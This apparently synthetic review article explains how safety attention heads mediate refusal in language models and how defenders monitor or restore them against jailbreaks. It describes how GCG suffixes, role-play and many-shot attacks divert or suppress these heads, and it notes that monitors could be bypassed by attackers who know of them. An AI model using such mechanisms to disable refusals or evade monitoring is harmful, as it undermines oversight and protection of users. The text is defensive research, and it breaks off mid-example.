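# Defenses that monitor or reinforce safety-critical attention heads in language models

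## Attention heads, refusal and jailbreaks

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one place in a text to another. A chat model has hundreds of them, and some, which researchers call safety heads, contribute far more than others to refusing harmful requests. Jailbreaks, prompts built to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, often work by weakening safety heads. Several research groups have therefore proposed defenses that monitor these heads, strengthen them, protect them during later training, or make the model less dependent on them.

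### How an attention head works

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP), which processes each token's vector separately.

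The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A head works in two steps. It begins by setting its attention weights, the shares of its attention that go to each token. From the state at the current position *i* it computes a query vector, and from the state at each position *j* a key vector, using matrices that the model learned in training. The dot product of query and key measures how well the two match, and the softmax function turns these matches into weights:

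$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a query or key. Longer vectors tend to give larger dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues divided by the square root of *d*ₖ because they suspected that large products would leave the softmax with almost no gradient. The sum stops at position *i* because a model that writes text one token at a time cannot use later tokens. The weights at each position sum to one, so a head can give more attention to one token only by giving less to others.

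In the second step the head computes a value vector for each token, adds the values up in proportion to the weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The vector *o*ᵢ is the head's output. The model adds the outputs of all the heads in a layer to the residual stream at position *i*. The 2017 paper instead describes joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying once by a large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that the two descriptions are equivalent. The additive one is more useful here because it gives each head its own contribution, which a researcher can measure or delete. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that the choice of tokens a head draws on is separable from what it copies from them, so a defense can change a head's attention weights without changing the rest of the head.

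A small example of the arithmetic uses a prompt of three tokens: "make", "poison", and a marker that ends the user's turn. The head is working at the marker, just before the reply begins. In this example, *d*ₖ is 4, so its square root is 2. Each value has two entries and has already passed through the output matrix.

| Token | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
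| make | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (1, 0) |
| poison | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (0, 4) |
| end marker | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (2, 0) |

The head output is 0.114 × (1, 0) + 0.844 × (0, 4) + 0.042 × (2, 0), or about (0.20, 3.38), and nearly all of it comes from "poison".

### The refusal direction

To say that a head contributes to refusal, one needs a way to recognize refusal inside the model. The usual one comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model has processed the request but has not yet started its answer. For each layer *l* and each of these positions *i* they subtracted one average from the other:

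$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

where μ is the mean activation over the harmful instructions and ν the mean over the harmless ones. This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. On separate prompts, they then looked for the candidate that stopped refusals when they removed it and caused refusals when they added it, while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible. The winner is the refusal direction.

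There is fairly strong evidence that this direction causes refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

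A single refusal direction is a reasonable first measurement, but it probably misses some of the structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differ. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy are closer to one another than to those for requests that are underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look harmful). In models that reason at length before answering, there is more than one sensible place to measure the direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes the same difference of means over either the last tokens of the prompt or the whole reasoning trace.

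Given a refusal direction, the contribution of a head is the projection of its output onto that direction:

$$c_h = o_h \cdot \hat{r}, \qquad \hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$$

If the refusal direction in the example above is (0.6, 0.8), the head contributes 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 3.38, or about 2.82. A head whose output is at right angles to the refusal direction contributes nothing, however large that output is.

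Studies vary this method, and the variations can change which heads rank highest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the absolute value of the projection, so a head that pushes against refusal can rank as high as one that pushes toward it. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) keeps the sign. It also traces the refusal direction backward through the value and output matrices of earlier layers, so an early head's score includes information that later heads pass on, which a direct projection would miss.

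### Safety heads and ablation

A safety head is an attention head that contributes strongly to refusing harmful requests, as measured by whatever test a study uses. The projection is one such test. Another is ablation, which means removing or suppressing a component to see what the model does without it. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ablate one head at a time and measure how far the model's probabilities for its reply shift. They call this score Ships, and they call a companion search for groups of heads Sahara. In their most striking result, ablating a single head raised the share of harmful queries that Llama-2-7b-chat answered from 4% to 64%. Yin and colleagues use a statistical test that counts a head as a safety head if its scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than half.

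These tests may pick out different heads. Projection measures what a head adds to the residual stream, while ablation measures what the model loses when the head is removed. A head may score high on projection but low on ablation if other heads can compensate for its removal.

Ablation itself comes in several forms, which Zhou and colleagues set out:

- Setting the head output to zero. The head in the example would then contribute 0 to refusal instead of 2.82.
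- Making attention uniform, so that the head draws equally on every token up to the current one. With weights of one third each, the example head outputs (1, 1.33) and still contributes about 1.67. It goes on copying information but no longer selects what to copy.
- Scaling the values down by a very small factor, which leaves the attention weights as they were and shrinks the output almost to nothing.

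Any count of the heads a model "depends on" is therefore specific to the ablation and the ranking used to get it. The count should also be reported as a share of all the model's heads. The Llama-2 and Llama-3 models that Huang and colleagues studied have 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, so 50 heads would be about 5% of the total.

### What jailbreaks do to the heads

Tests of these defenses mostly use four kinds of attack. In automated suffix search, a program looks for a string, usually meaningless to a human reader, that gets the model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model rewrites the request until the target model complies. Role-play templates such as AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian") are stock texts that assign the model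 a persona at odds with its safety training. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), the model's tendency to continue a pattern then overrides its safety training. AutoDAN, another automated search, also comes up often.

Arditi and colleagues studied how one such suffix works inside a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They compared the behavior of the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, a random suffix, and the adversarial suffix. Without a suffix, these heads attend mainly to the instruction. The adversarial suffix shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix, and their contribution to refusal fell steeply. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect, so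 extra text alone does not explain it.

Adding a fourth token whose dot product with the query is 10 and whose value is zero reproduces the pattern in the toy example. The new token takes 86% of the attention, which lowers the weight on "poison" from 0.84 to 0.12 and the head's contribution to refusal from 2.82 to about 0.39. The word "poison" is still in the prompt with the same key and value, which is the basic reason to think that a defense could work by restoring attention that a jailbreak has diverted. But the experiment behind this idea covers a single suffix on a single model, as its authors say, and a role-play template might well act on the heads differently.

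Most of these studies report an attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. Some report the attack rejection rate, the share that the model refuses. Both depend on who or what judges the answers. For *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for attacks and defenses, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases agreed with the experts only 56% of the time and wrongly flagged 64% of the acceptable cases as jailbreaks. The best judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with a custom prompt, agreed 91% of the time. Small differences in these rates between studies that use different judges probably mean little.

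### Where a defender can act

There are four points at which a defender can make use of safety heads.

A defender can monitor selected attention heads while the model processes a prompt, and raise an alarm if their activations resemble those that harmful requests produce. Yin and colleagues' detector works this way and needs only one pass through the model. The monitor may be a simple threshold or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the activations. Neither changes the model, and the operator decides how to respond to an alarm.

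A more active defense changes the heads' attention at inference, while the model is answering. If a jailbreak has drawn attention away from the harmful part of a prompt, the defender can raise the attention weights on that part again so that the model's own refusal mechanism can act on it. To do this, the defender needs a way to identify the harmful part.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, can weaken refusal even when the new data are harmless, as Arditi and colleagues note from earlier research. A defender can constrain fine-tuning so that it changes the safety heads little or not at all.

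The last option is to change safety training so that refusal depends on more heads. Huang and colleagues do this by switching off random heads during training, which keeps the model from relying on any small group of them.

### What an attacker may have

Whether a defense works depends on what the attacker knows and can do. In the easiest case for the defender, the attacker has only fixed prompts, written for another model or for the same model without its defense. Researchers often test with such prompts because public collections exist, including one by Chao and colleagues, who warn that attacks carried over from undefended models give only a lower bound on the success rate of the worst attack. A defense may stop an old prompt and still fail against a slightly different one.

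An attacker can send a model a prompt, read the answer and try again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this black-box access and considers such attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. PAIR uses this kind of access, and AIM needs even less because its text is fixed in advance.

An attacker with full knowledge, or white-box access, can inspect the model's parameters and internal activations. GCG needs this access to the model on which it runs its search. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of any defenses in place, and NIST says the main reason to study such attackers is to test a system against the worst case. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimized against the defended model. Full knowledge makes adaptive attacks much easier, though an attacker who can only query the model can also adapt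 by trial and error.

Finally, the attacker may control the weights, either through a public fine-tuning service or because the developer has released the model for download. Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter open model costs less than $5 in computing. Someone who runs a private copy of a model can leave out any alarm or attention adjustment that the developer's own servers apply. Changes made in safety training are stored in the weights, so the copy includes them, although the attacker can try to train them away. The defender is in a better position with a fine-tuning service, because the provider still runs the training and can restrict what it changes.

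## The case for reading attention heads as an alarm

An alarm that reads a model's activations is useful against a jailbreak only if the activations still show that the request is harmful after the attack has stopped the refusal. Supporters of such alarms argue that the activations usually do. They hold that a model recognizes a harmful request and refuses it in separate steps, so an attack needs to break only the connection between them, which leaves the recognition intact.

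Yin and colleagues give the most detailed evidence for this view, from a study of what individual heads do when an attack succeeds.

### Tracing refusal back to single heads

The study mainly covers Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers started with about 10,000 attack prompts, made with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking and other methods. They kept the successful ones, where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left only 176 prompts for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

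They took the refusal direction from the middle of each model, at layer 12 in Llama-3 and layer 14 in Llama-2. To score heads in earlier layers, they carried the direction backward with a rule from linear algebra. For any matrix *W*,

$$(Wx) \cdot r = x \cdot (W^\top r)$$

so the vector *W*ᵀ*r* is the direction in the input that produces *r* in the output. A head's value and output matrices are both linear, and applying the rule to each of them gives

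$$u_h = W_{O,h}^\top r^{(l)}, \qquad r^{(l-1)} = \sum_h W_{V,h}^\top u_h$$

The first formula turns the refusal direction at layer *l* into a direction *u*ₕ for head *h*. The second adds up the results for all heads to get the direction one layer down, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the first layer. A head's score is the dot product of *u*ₕ with the head's weighted sum of values at the end of the instruction:

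$$s_h = u_h \cdot \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

In the layer where the tracing starts, this equals the ordinary projection of the head output onto the refusal direction. In the layers below, it is an approximation because the tracing ignores the feed-forward networks and the normalization steps, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The second formula also counts only what passes through the heads of the layer above, although a head's output also reaches the middle layers directly through the residual stream.

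The next step compares each head's scores on three sets of prompts: harmless ones, harmful ones that the model refuses, and successful attacks. For each set the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores and then measured the area that two curves share:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min(p_1(x), p_2(x))\, dx$$

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 0 if the distributions share no values. Suppose a head's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 on harmless prompts and from 1.5 to 3.5 on harmful ones. Both distributions cover the range from 1.5 to 2, which contains a quarter of each, so the overlap is 0.25.

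A head passes the first filter if its scores on harmful and harmless prompts have an overlap below 0.5. The second filter compares its scores on plain harmful prompts with those on successful attacks. If that overlap is high, the attack has left the head's behavior largely unchanged. If it is below 0.5, the attack has changed the head's behavior, and the average score shows the direction of the change.

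| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads analyzed | 416 | 480 |
| Stable under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Suppressed by attack | 21 | 20 |
| Strengthened by attack | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The exact counts mean little because they depend heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 gives Llama-3 7 suppressed and 8 strengthened heads, while raising it to 0.6 gives 45 and 51. It matters more that most heads that distinguish harmful from harmless requests still do so during a successful attack.

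### Suppressing the early heads

These results are correlations, so Yin and colleagues also intervened on the heads. They took harmful requests that the models nearly always refused without a jailbreak, and pushed the outputs of the suppressed heads away from refusal. Changing 8 heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95.0% on Llama-3-8B and 81.6% on Llama-2-7B. Changing all the suppressed heads raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%. Changing the same number of random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

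In a test of the larger Llama-3-70B with only 50 requests, 8 heads had almost no effect, and it took about 40 to reach 97%. But this model has five times as many heads as the smaller one (5,120 against 1,024), so the share needed is about 0.8% in both.

This experiment supports the alarm by showing that changing a small group of early heads can stop a model from refusing while the rest of the network keeps working. It does not show that real jailbreaks take this route, and the authors claim only that the route is sufficient. The intervention drives the heads against refusal, which is stronger than ablating them, so the result does not show that deleting the same 8 heads would disable refusal.

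An alarm also requires the signal in the middle layers to survive, but it survives only partly. The table gives the average absolute value of the middle-layer heads' activations along the refusal direction.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.0086 | 0.397 |
| Successful attack | 0.0062 | 0.222 |
| Successful attack, strengthened heads suppressed | 0.0053 | 0.181 |

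A successful attack therefore removes 28% of this activity in Llama-3 and 44% in Llama-2. Suppressing the strengthened heads as well removes 14% and 18% of what is left, respectively. These heads help sustain the signal, but most of it must come from elsewhere. The comparison doesn't include harmless requests as a baseline, so it cannot show how much of the remaining activity is specific to harmful ones. Determining that requires measuring how well a detector performs.

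### Which words move the heads

Because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, it is possible to divide its score among them. Yin and colleagues define the contribution of token *k* as

$$z_k = a_k \, \frac{v_k \cdot u_h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *a*ₖ is the attention weight on the token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's projection on harmless prompts. The attention weights sum to one, so the contributions add up to the head's whole standardized score. The researchers then separated the words of the harmful request from the words that the attack had added.

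The harmful request itself has a median contribution close to zero in both the suppressed and the strengthened heads. The difference comes from the added text, whose median contribution is about −1.5 standard deviations in the suppressed heads and about +1.5 in the strengthened ones. In the toy example of a diverted head, the added token had a value of zero and only drew attention away. Here the added text also pushes the early heads below their level for a harmless prompt.

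Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks suppress particular heads and leave the representation of harm intact. But their results could also mean that the strengthened heads respond to the attack's own text. If so, an alarm built on those heads alone would mostly detect jailbreak templates. It might miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar template and flag a harmless request in a familiar one. The study's proposed detector is less exposed to this problem because it draws on many other components. In a role-play prompt that asked for a copyrighted film script, the words naming the film and the script raised the detector's score in all three models tested, though this is a single example.

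### A detector without training

The detector projects each component's output at the end of the instruction onto the refusal direction, this time without the backward tracing, and standardizes the result using the mean and standard deviation for harmless prompts. It then averages the *m* highest scores among components whose overlap between harmful and harmless prompts is below 0.3, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Yin and colleagues call this training-free because it involves no gradient descent, but they still use labeled prompts to choose the components and the threshold.

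The detector was tested on ten datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The results below average the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, then average across datasets, weighted by size. On Llama-3-8B, the detector scored 0.888. Treating the model's own refusals as the alarm scored 0.797, and WildGuard, a separate model trained to classify prompts, scored 0.880.

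The lead over WildGuard says little about jailbreaks, as the larger datasets and the three adversarial ones show:

| Dataset | Prompts | Detector on Llama-3-8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench (attacks) | 10,000 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| WildJailbreak (attacks) | 2,210 | 0.943 | 0.978 |
| HarmBench-Adversarial (attacks) | 1,138 | 0.891 | 0.922 |
| ToxicChat (real user conversations) | 5,083 | 0.804 | 0.707 |

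WildGuard scores slightly higher than the detector on all three collections of attacks, and the detector's overall lead comes mainly from ToxicChat. Still, the detector performs nearly as well as a dedicated safety model while adding almost no computation.

The comparison with the model's own refusals is better evidence for the underlying claim. On SALAD-Bench, the small model Gemma-2B's refusals score 0.270, while the detector reading its activations scores 0.976. The activations evidently contain information about harm that the model's behavior does not reflect. The detector's weakest result is 0.752, for Llama-2-7B, and on HarmBench-Adversarial it does worse than that model's own refusals (0.797 against 0.832). This is awkward because Llama-2-7B is one of the two models in which the researchers had worked out the mechanism.

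For Llama-3-8B, the detector takes the average of 875 out of 1,055 candidate components, so it is not an alarm on just a few safety heads. The model has only 1,024 attention heads, so the candidates must include something besides one reading per head. The number of components averaged varies widely between models, and for Gemma-27B it is only 38. Yin and colleagues say that they do not restrict the detector to either kind of head, and that their analysis of heads is meant to explain why the signal survives.

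### AISA: sixteen heads and a risk score

Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, built an alarm that relies on a few heads. They started with an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for helpfulness without safety data. More than 45% of its answers to two standard sets of harmful prompts were still refusals or only slightly helpful. They took this as a sign that models acquire some awareness of harmful intent during pretraining.

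Their method begins with a separate linear probe for every head. The probe reads the head's activation vector *a*ₕ at the last token of the prompt and returns a probability that the prompt is malicious:

$$p_h = \sigma(w_h \cdot a_h + b_h)$$

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights *w*ₕ and the constant *b*ₕ. As the model reads a prompt, the probes' predictions rise and fall with the content, but on malicious prompts they converge at the formatting tokens just before the reply, which is why the method uses the last token. Song and colleagues found no similar convergence on harmless prompts.

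They then rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes on validation prompts, keep the best 16, and average the probabilities to get a risk score:

$$q = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{h \in S} p_h$$

If twelve of the heads return 0.9 and four return 0.3, the risk score is 0.75. In Llama-3.1-8B, each probe has 128 weights and a constant, so the alarm's 16 probes have 2,064 parameters in total.

AISA also acts on the score. If *q* is 0.4 or less, the model answers normally. If *q* is 0.85 or more, the system forces a stock refusal. In between, it shifts the model's scores for the next token, ℓ, toward a set of scores *c* that favors refusal:

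$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell + \lambda(q)\,(c - \ell)$$

The factor λ grows with *q*, so AISA pushes the model strongly toward refusal on a prompt with a score of 0.75, but the model may still give a partial answer. The approach assumes that the model already gives refusal some probability on such prompts and that raising this probability is enough to make it refuse. On an uncensored Mistral-7B, AISA lowered the average harmfulness of answers to malicious test prompts from 2.66 to 1.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. It also causes some false refusals.

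AISA detected harmful prompts with a mean accuracy of 0.919 across 13 datasets using Llama-3.1-8B, and slightly over 0.920 using Llama-2-13B. GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, scored 0.920 on the same prompts. But five of the 13 datasets come from the collection that supplied the training data for AISA's probes. On the other eight, AISA with Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.931 and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.940. That is still a strong result for a method that adds two thousand numbers to an 8-billion-parameter model. AISA's clearest weakness was on AEGIS-2, a manually labeled safety dataset, where its accuracy was 0.72 and GPT-5-mini's was 0.80.

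Song and colleagues credit half of AISA's success to the training data. They assembled about 14,000 prompts from four sources, including harmless prompts that look suspicious and nine kinds of automated jailbreak. Every trainable detector they tried did better with this collection than with AEGIS-2, which is more than twice as large. AISA performed best with either dataset, so the heads also contribute. But a defender who trains the same probes on poorly chosen prompts should expect a worse alarm.

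The researchers compared the probe weights for ordinary, uncensored and safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and for one that others had deliberately fine-tuned on illicit material. Many pairs of probes from different versions had a cosine similarity above 0.265, a level that two random vectors with 128 entries rarely exceed. Fine-tuning that changed whether the model refused had apparently left much of the sign of harm in place. This extends Yin and colleagues' result from prompts that stop a refusal to changes in the weights.

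The tests leave out GCG-type suffixes, which Song and colleagues consider easy to disrupt and say take a lot of computation to produce. The tests also cover only attackers who do not know about the defense.

### Heads or whole layers

Song and colleagues trained probes to detect harm at 15 positions in each layer, including the residual stream and the feed-forward network. Probes at most positions were at least as accurate as specialized safety models were in published results on the same dataset. Individual heads gave the lowest accuracy on average, but the best few gave the highest of all, so the advantage of reading heads comes entirely from selecting the right ones.

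Some of this advantage may come from choosing among more candidates. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads but only 32 residual-stream positions of a given type, and the best of 1,024 noisy measurements will tend to look better than the best of 32. For its main results, AISA protects against this by ranking the heads on validation prompts and testing them on other prompts.

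Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared whole-layer outputs with the combined output of each layer's attention heads. They compressed the activations to 20 features per prompt and trained a small classifier for every layer of eight models. With either type of output, the classifiers could distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts, starting in the early layers. One of the eight models was Mamba, which has no attention heads, so the signal these classifiers detect does not require attention. The classifiers may also be detecting something other than harm, since they learned to recognize jailbreak prompts, which were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore the rules.

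In a second experiment, on a Llama-3.1-8B whose safety behavior others had removed, Kadali and Papalexakis skipped the parts of the network that their classifiers flagged. Skipping whole layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts with a proper answer, compared with 61 and 92 when they skipped only the attention components. They infer that layers contain more of the computation relevant to jailbreaks. They may be right, but skipping a layer also removes more of the model, and they counted garbled output as a successful defense. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about where to place an alarm that reads activations without changing them.

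The best reason to read only a few heads is probably that the detector then transfers better to new kinds of prompt. In AISA, accuracy over all datasets rises quickly as heads are added, peaks and then declines, especially in uncensored models. Work on models that process images also supports this.

### Models that see images

Vision-language models take images as well as text, and an attacker can put the harmful part of a request into the picture. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the heads of several such models, just before the first word of the answer, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. More than half of the heads exceeded 80% accuracy with several hundred training examples, but few did with only two. The researchers call these few the safety heads, reasoning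 that a head whose probe succeeds after so little training must represent the distinction very clearly.

Their detector joins the activations of the selected heads into one vector and applies logistic regression, the same kind of simple classifier as AISA's probes. If it raises an alarm, the system adds a warning to the prompt and still lets the model answer, so a false alarm may do no harm. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the attack success rate on a benchmark of harmful image prompts from 87.2% to 3.6%, while the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 94.9% to 90.0%. The evaluation counts refusals by keyword, which can be quite inaccurate, but counting errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop in attack success.

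Zheng and colleagues also tested the detector, without retraining, on a second dataset with different kinds of image and text. It was 88.6% accurate there, about ten points lower than a detector trained on that dataset. Adding heads kept improving accuracy on the original data, but accuracy on the new data peaked at roughly 16 to 40 heads and then fell, presumably because the additional heads had picked up features specific to the first dataset. Probes on the image encoder, which processes the picture before it reaches the language model, scored 93% or more on the first dataset but 50%, no better than chance, on the second. Reading the language model's heads seems to work better because they have access to both the image and the text.

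Adding images may weaken the signal. The same researchers counted fewer safety heads in LLaVA when it received an image than when it received text alone, and its refusal rate was also lower. Safety fine-tuning raised both. This correlation comes from one family of models and does not establish that having fewer safety heads caused the lower refusal rate.

### Heads that discriminate and heads that refuse

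The main difficulty is that these alarms use components chosen for how well they separate harmful from harmless prompts, and ablating those components might not disable refusal. A head may carry a clear copy of information that the refusal mechanism gets from elsewhere. Kadali and Papalexakis say that high separability in their own classifiers is not evidence that a layer causes the behavior.

Zheng and colleagues ablated 32 probe-selected heads at a time to test their effect on refusal. Ablating heads chosen with two training examples lowered the refusal rate by 15% and left general ability almost unchanged, while heads chosen with more data were less specific to safety. The paper is inconsistent about whether refusals rose or fell in some conditions, so a separate test on images with hidden adversarial noise is useful. In that test, removing 32 of the selected heads raised the attack success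 rate only from 65% to 70%, but removing 64 raised it to 93%. Probe-selected heads therefore seem to influence refusal somewhat, but a large effect requires removing many of them.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, offer the clearest evidence that the two roles can belong to different heads. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model" in a request for building instructions. Their detection score is the average change in the attention weight that the last token gives to that word:

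$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[a_h(\text{harmful word}) - a_h(\text{neutral word})\right]$$

In the toy example, the word "poison" has an attention weight of 0.84. If a neutral word replaced it and had a dot product of 2 with the query instead of 6, that word's weight would be 0.42, and the head's detection score would also be 0.42. To find refusal heads, Chu and colleagues instead projected each head's output during the reply onto a refusal direction. Detection heads were mainly in the early and middle layers, and refusal heads were mainly in the late ones.

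They then tested how much the refusal heads depend on the detection heads. They ran a model on the harmful prompt but replaced only the detection heads' outputs with those from the neutral prompt. If the refusal heads got all their information from the detection heads, their activity should have dropped to its level for the neutral prompt. The replacement closed 19.5% to 34.6% of that gap in five models and 0.7% in Llama-3-8B. Putting the detection heads' outputs from the harmful prompt into the neutral run had a larger effect, 39% to 71% in the five models and 18% in Llama-3-8B. So detection heads feed refusal heads, but most of the difference on a harmful prompt reaches the refusal heads by other routes. Neither of the two text detectors uses this attention score to select heads, so the result applies to them only by analogy.

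A more direct test for single heads would check whether changing a head alters the model's judgment of harm or only its willingness to answer. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) proposes such a test, which scales the activations of safety heads during a task that separates judging a request from refusing it, then checks whether the judgment reverses.

The heads' location also varies with the selection method. AISA's probes mostly select heads in the middle layers. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) ranks heads in vision-language models by how far ablating them shifts the final layer's activations on harmful prompts, and finds the top-ranked heads concentrated in the earlier layers. Yin and colleagues' suppressed heads are in the early layers and their strengthened heads are in the middle layers. These studies use different models and measures, so the agreement may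 be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that probing and ablation identify different parts of the process.

This separation is partly useful for an alarm. A successful attack has to overcome the heads that control refusal, so those heads are poor sensors. Heads outside that route can keep their signal during an attack, and the operator can act on it when the model fails to refuse. But an attack may disrupt those heads as well. The safest signal to monitor would be one that the model needs to understand and carry out the harmful request, because an attacker could not remove it without spoiling the answer. None of these studies shows that the heads they read carry such a signal, and an attacker who knows about the monitor can look for prompts that bypass both refusal and the monitor.

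## The case for restoring attention to the harmful request

Defenses that restore attention are meant to make the model refuse without an operator having to act on an alarm. A chat model usually refuses a harmful request that arrives alone, and the request's words are still in the prompt when jailbreak text surrounds them. If the heads that drive refusal have merely stopped attending to those words, increasing attention to them should restore the refusal, with no further training and no separate harm classifier.

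The argument depends on whether jailbreaks work by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request, and on whether a defender can direct attention back to it.

### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention a request loses during an attack. At the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, they added up the weights that a head gives to the words of the request. They then divided the total by the total for the same request without any jailbreak text:

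$$\mathrm{AR}_h = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} a_{nj} \ \text{(with jailbreak text)}}{\sum_{j \in R} a_{nj} \ \text{(request alone)}}$$

Here *R* is the set of tokens in the request and *n* is the last token of the prompt. Hu and colleagues call this ratio the attention rate. If a head gives the request 50% of its attention when the request stands alone and 15% when a suffix follows it, the head's attention rate is 0.3.

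Hu and colleagues ran GCG for 2,000 steps on 100 harmful requests against four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. On Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end, a decline they call attention slipping. The other three models followed the same pattern. The rate starts below 1 because any added text takes some attention, but the suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length cannot explain the further fall.

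AutoDAN and many-shot prompts show no such clear progression from failure to success, so the researchers instead replaced a random share of the attack text with the letter "x". They measured the attention rate and the attack success rate at five levels of masking, from all of the text to none of it. The more of the attack text they left intact, the more often the attack succeeded and the lower the attention rate was.

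This is weaker evidence than the GCG result. Meaningful text probably draws more attention than a row of x's even when it is harmless, so a comparison with ordinary text of the same length would be needed to tell whether the attack has an effect of its own. The attention rate also covers every head in a model, most of which have no known role in refusal. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contribute most to refusal and saw the same shift of attention, but only for one suffix on one small model. Together, the two studies make it likely that GCG suffixes divert attention from the request, but the evidence that other attacks do the same is more tentative.

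Hu and colleagues also examined two older defenses. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers to them. Token Highlighter shrinks the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the tokens that do most to make the model comply. Neither was designed to affect attention, but as the researchers strengthened either one against GCG prompts, the attack success rate fell and the attention rate rose. This fits the theory, although any defense that garbles a suffix would probably return some attention to the request as a by-product.

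### Attention Sharpening

The defense that Hu and colleagues built on this finding is called Attention Sharpening. It divides the query-key scores by a temperature *T* below 1 before the softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them:

$$a'_{ij} = A_i \, \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / (T\sqrt{d_k})\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / (T\sqrt{d_k})\right)}$$

The sum runs over the *n* tokens of the prompt, and *A*ᵢ is the total attention that the head originally gave to the prompt. The defense therefore changes how a head divides its attention within the prompt, but not how it splits attention between the prompt and the reply generated so far. It needs no extra pass through the model.

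Dividing the scores by *T* has the same effect as raising each weight to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. Suppose a head splits its attention 60/40 between two tokens. At *T* = 0.5 the weights become

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = \frac{0.36}{0.52} \approx 0.69$$

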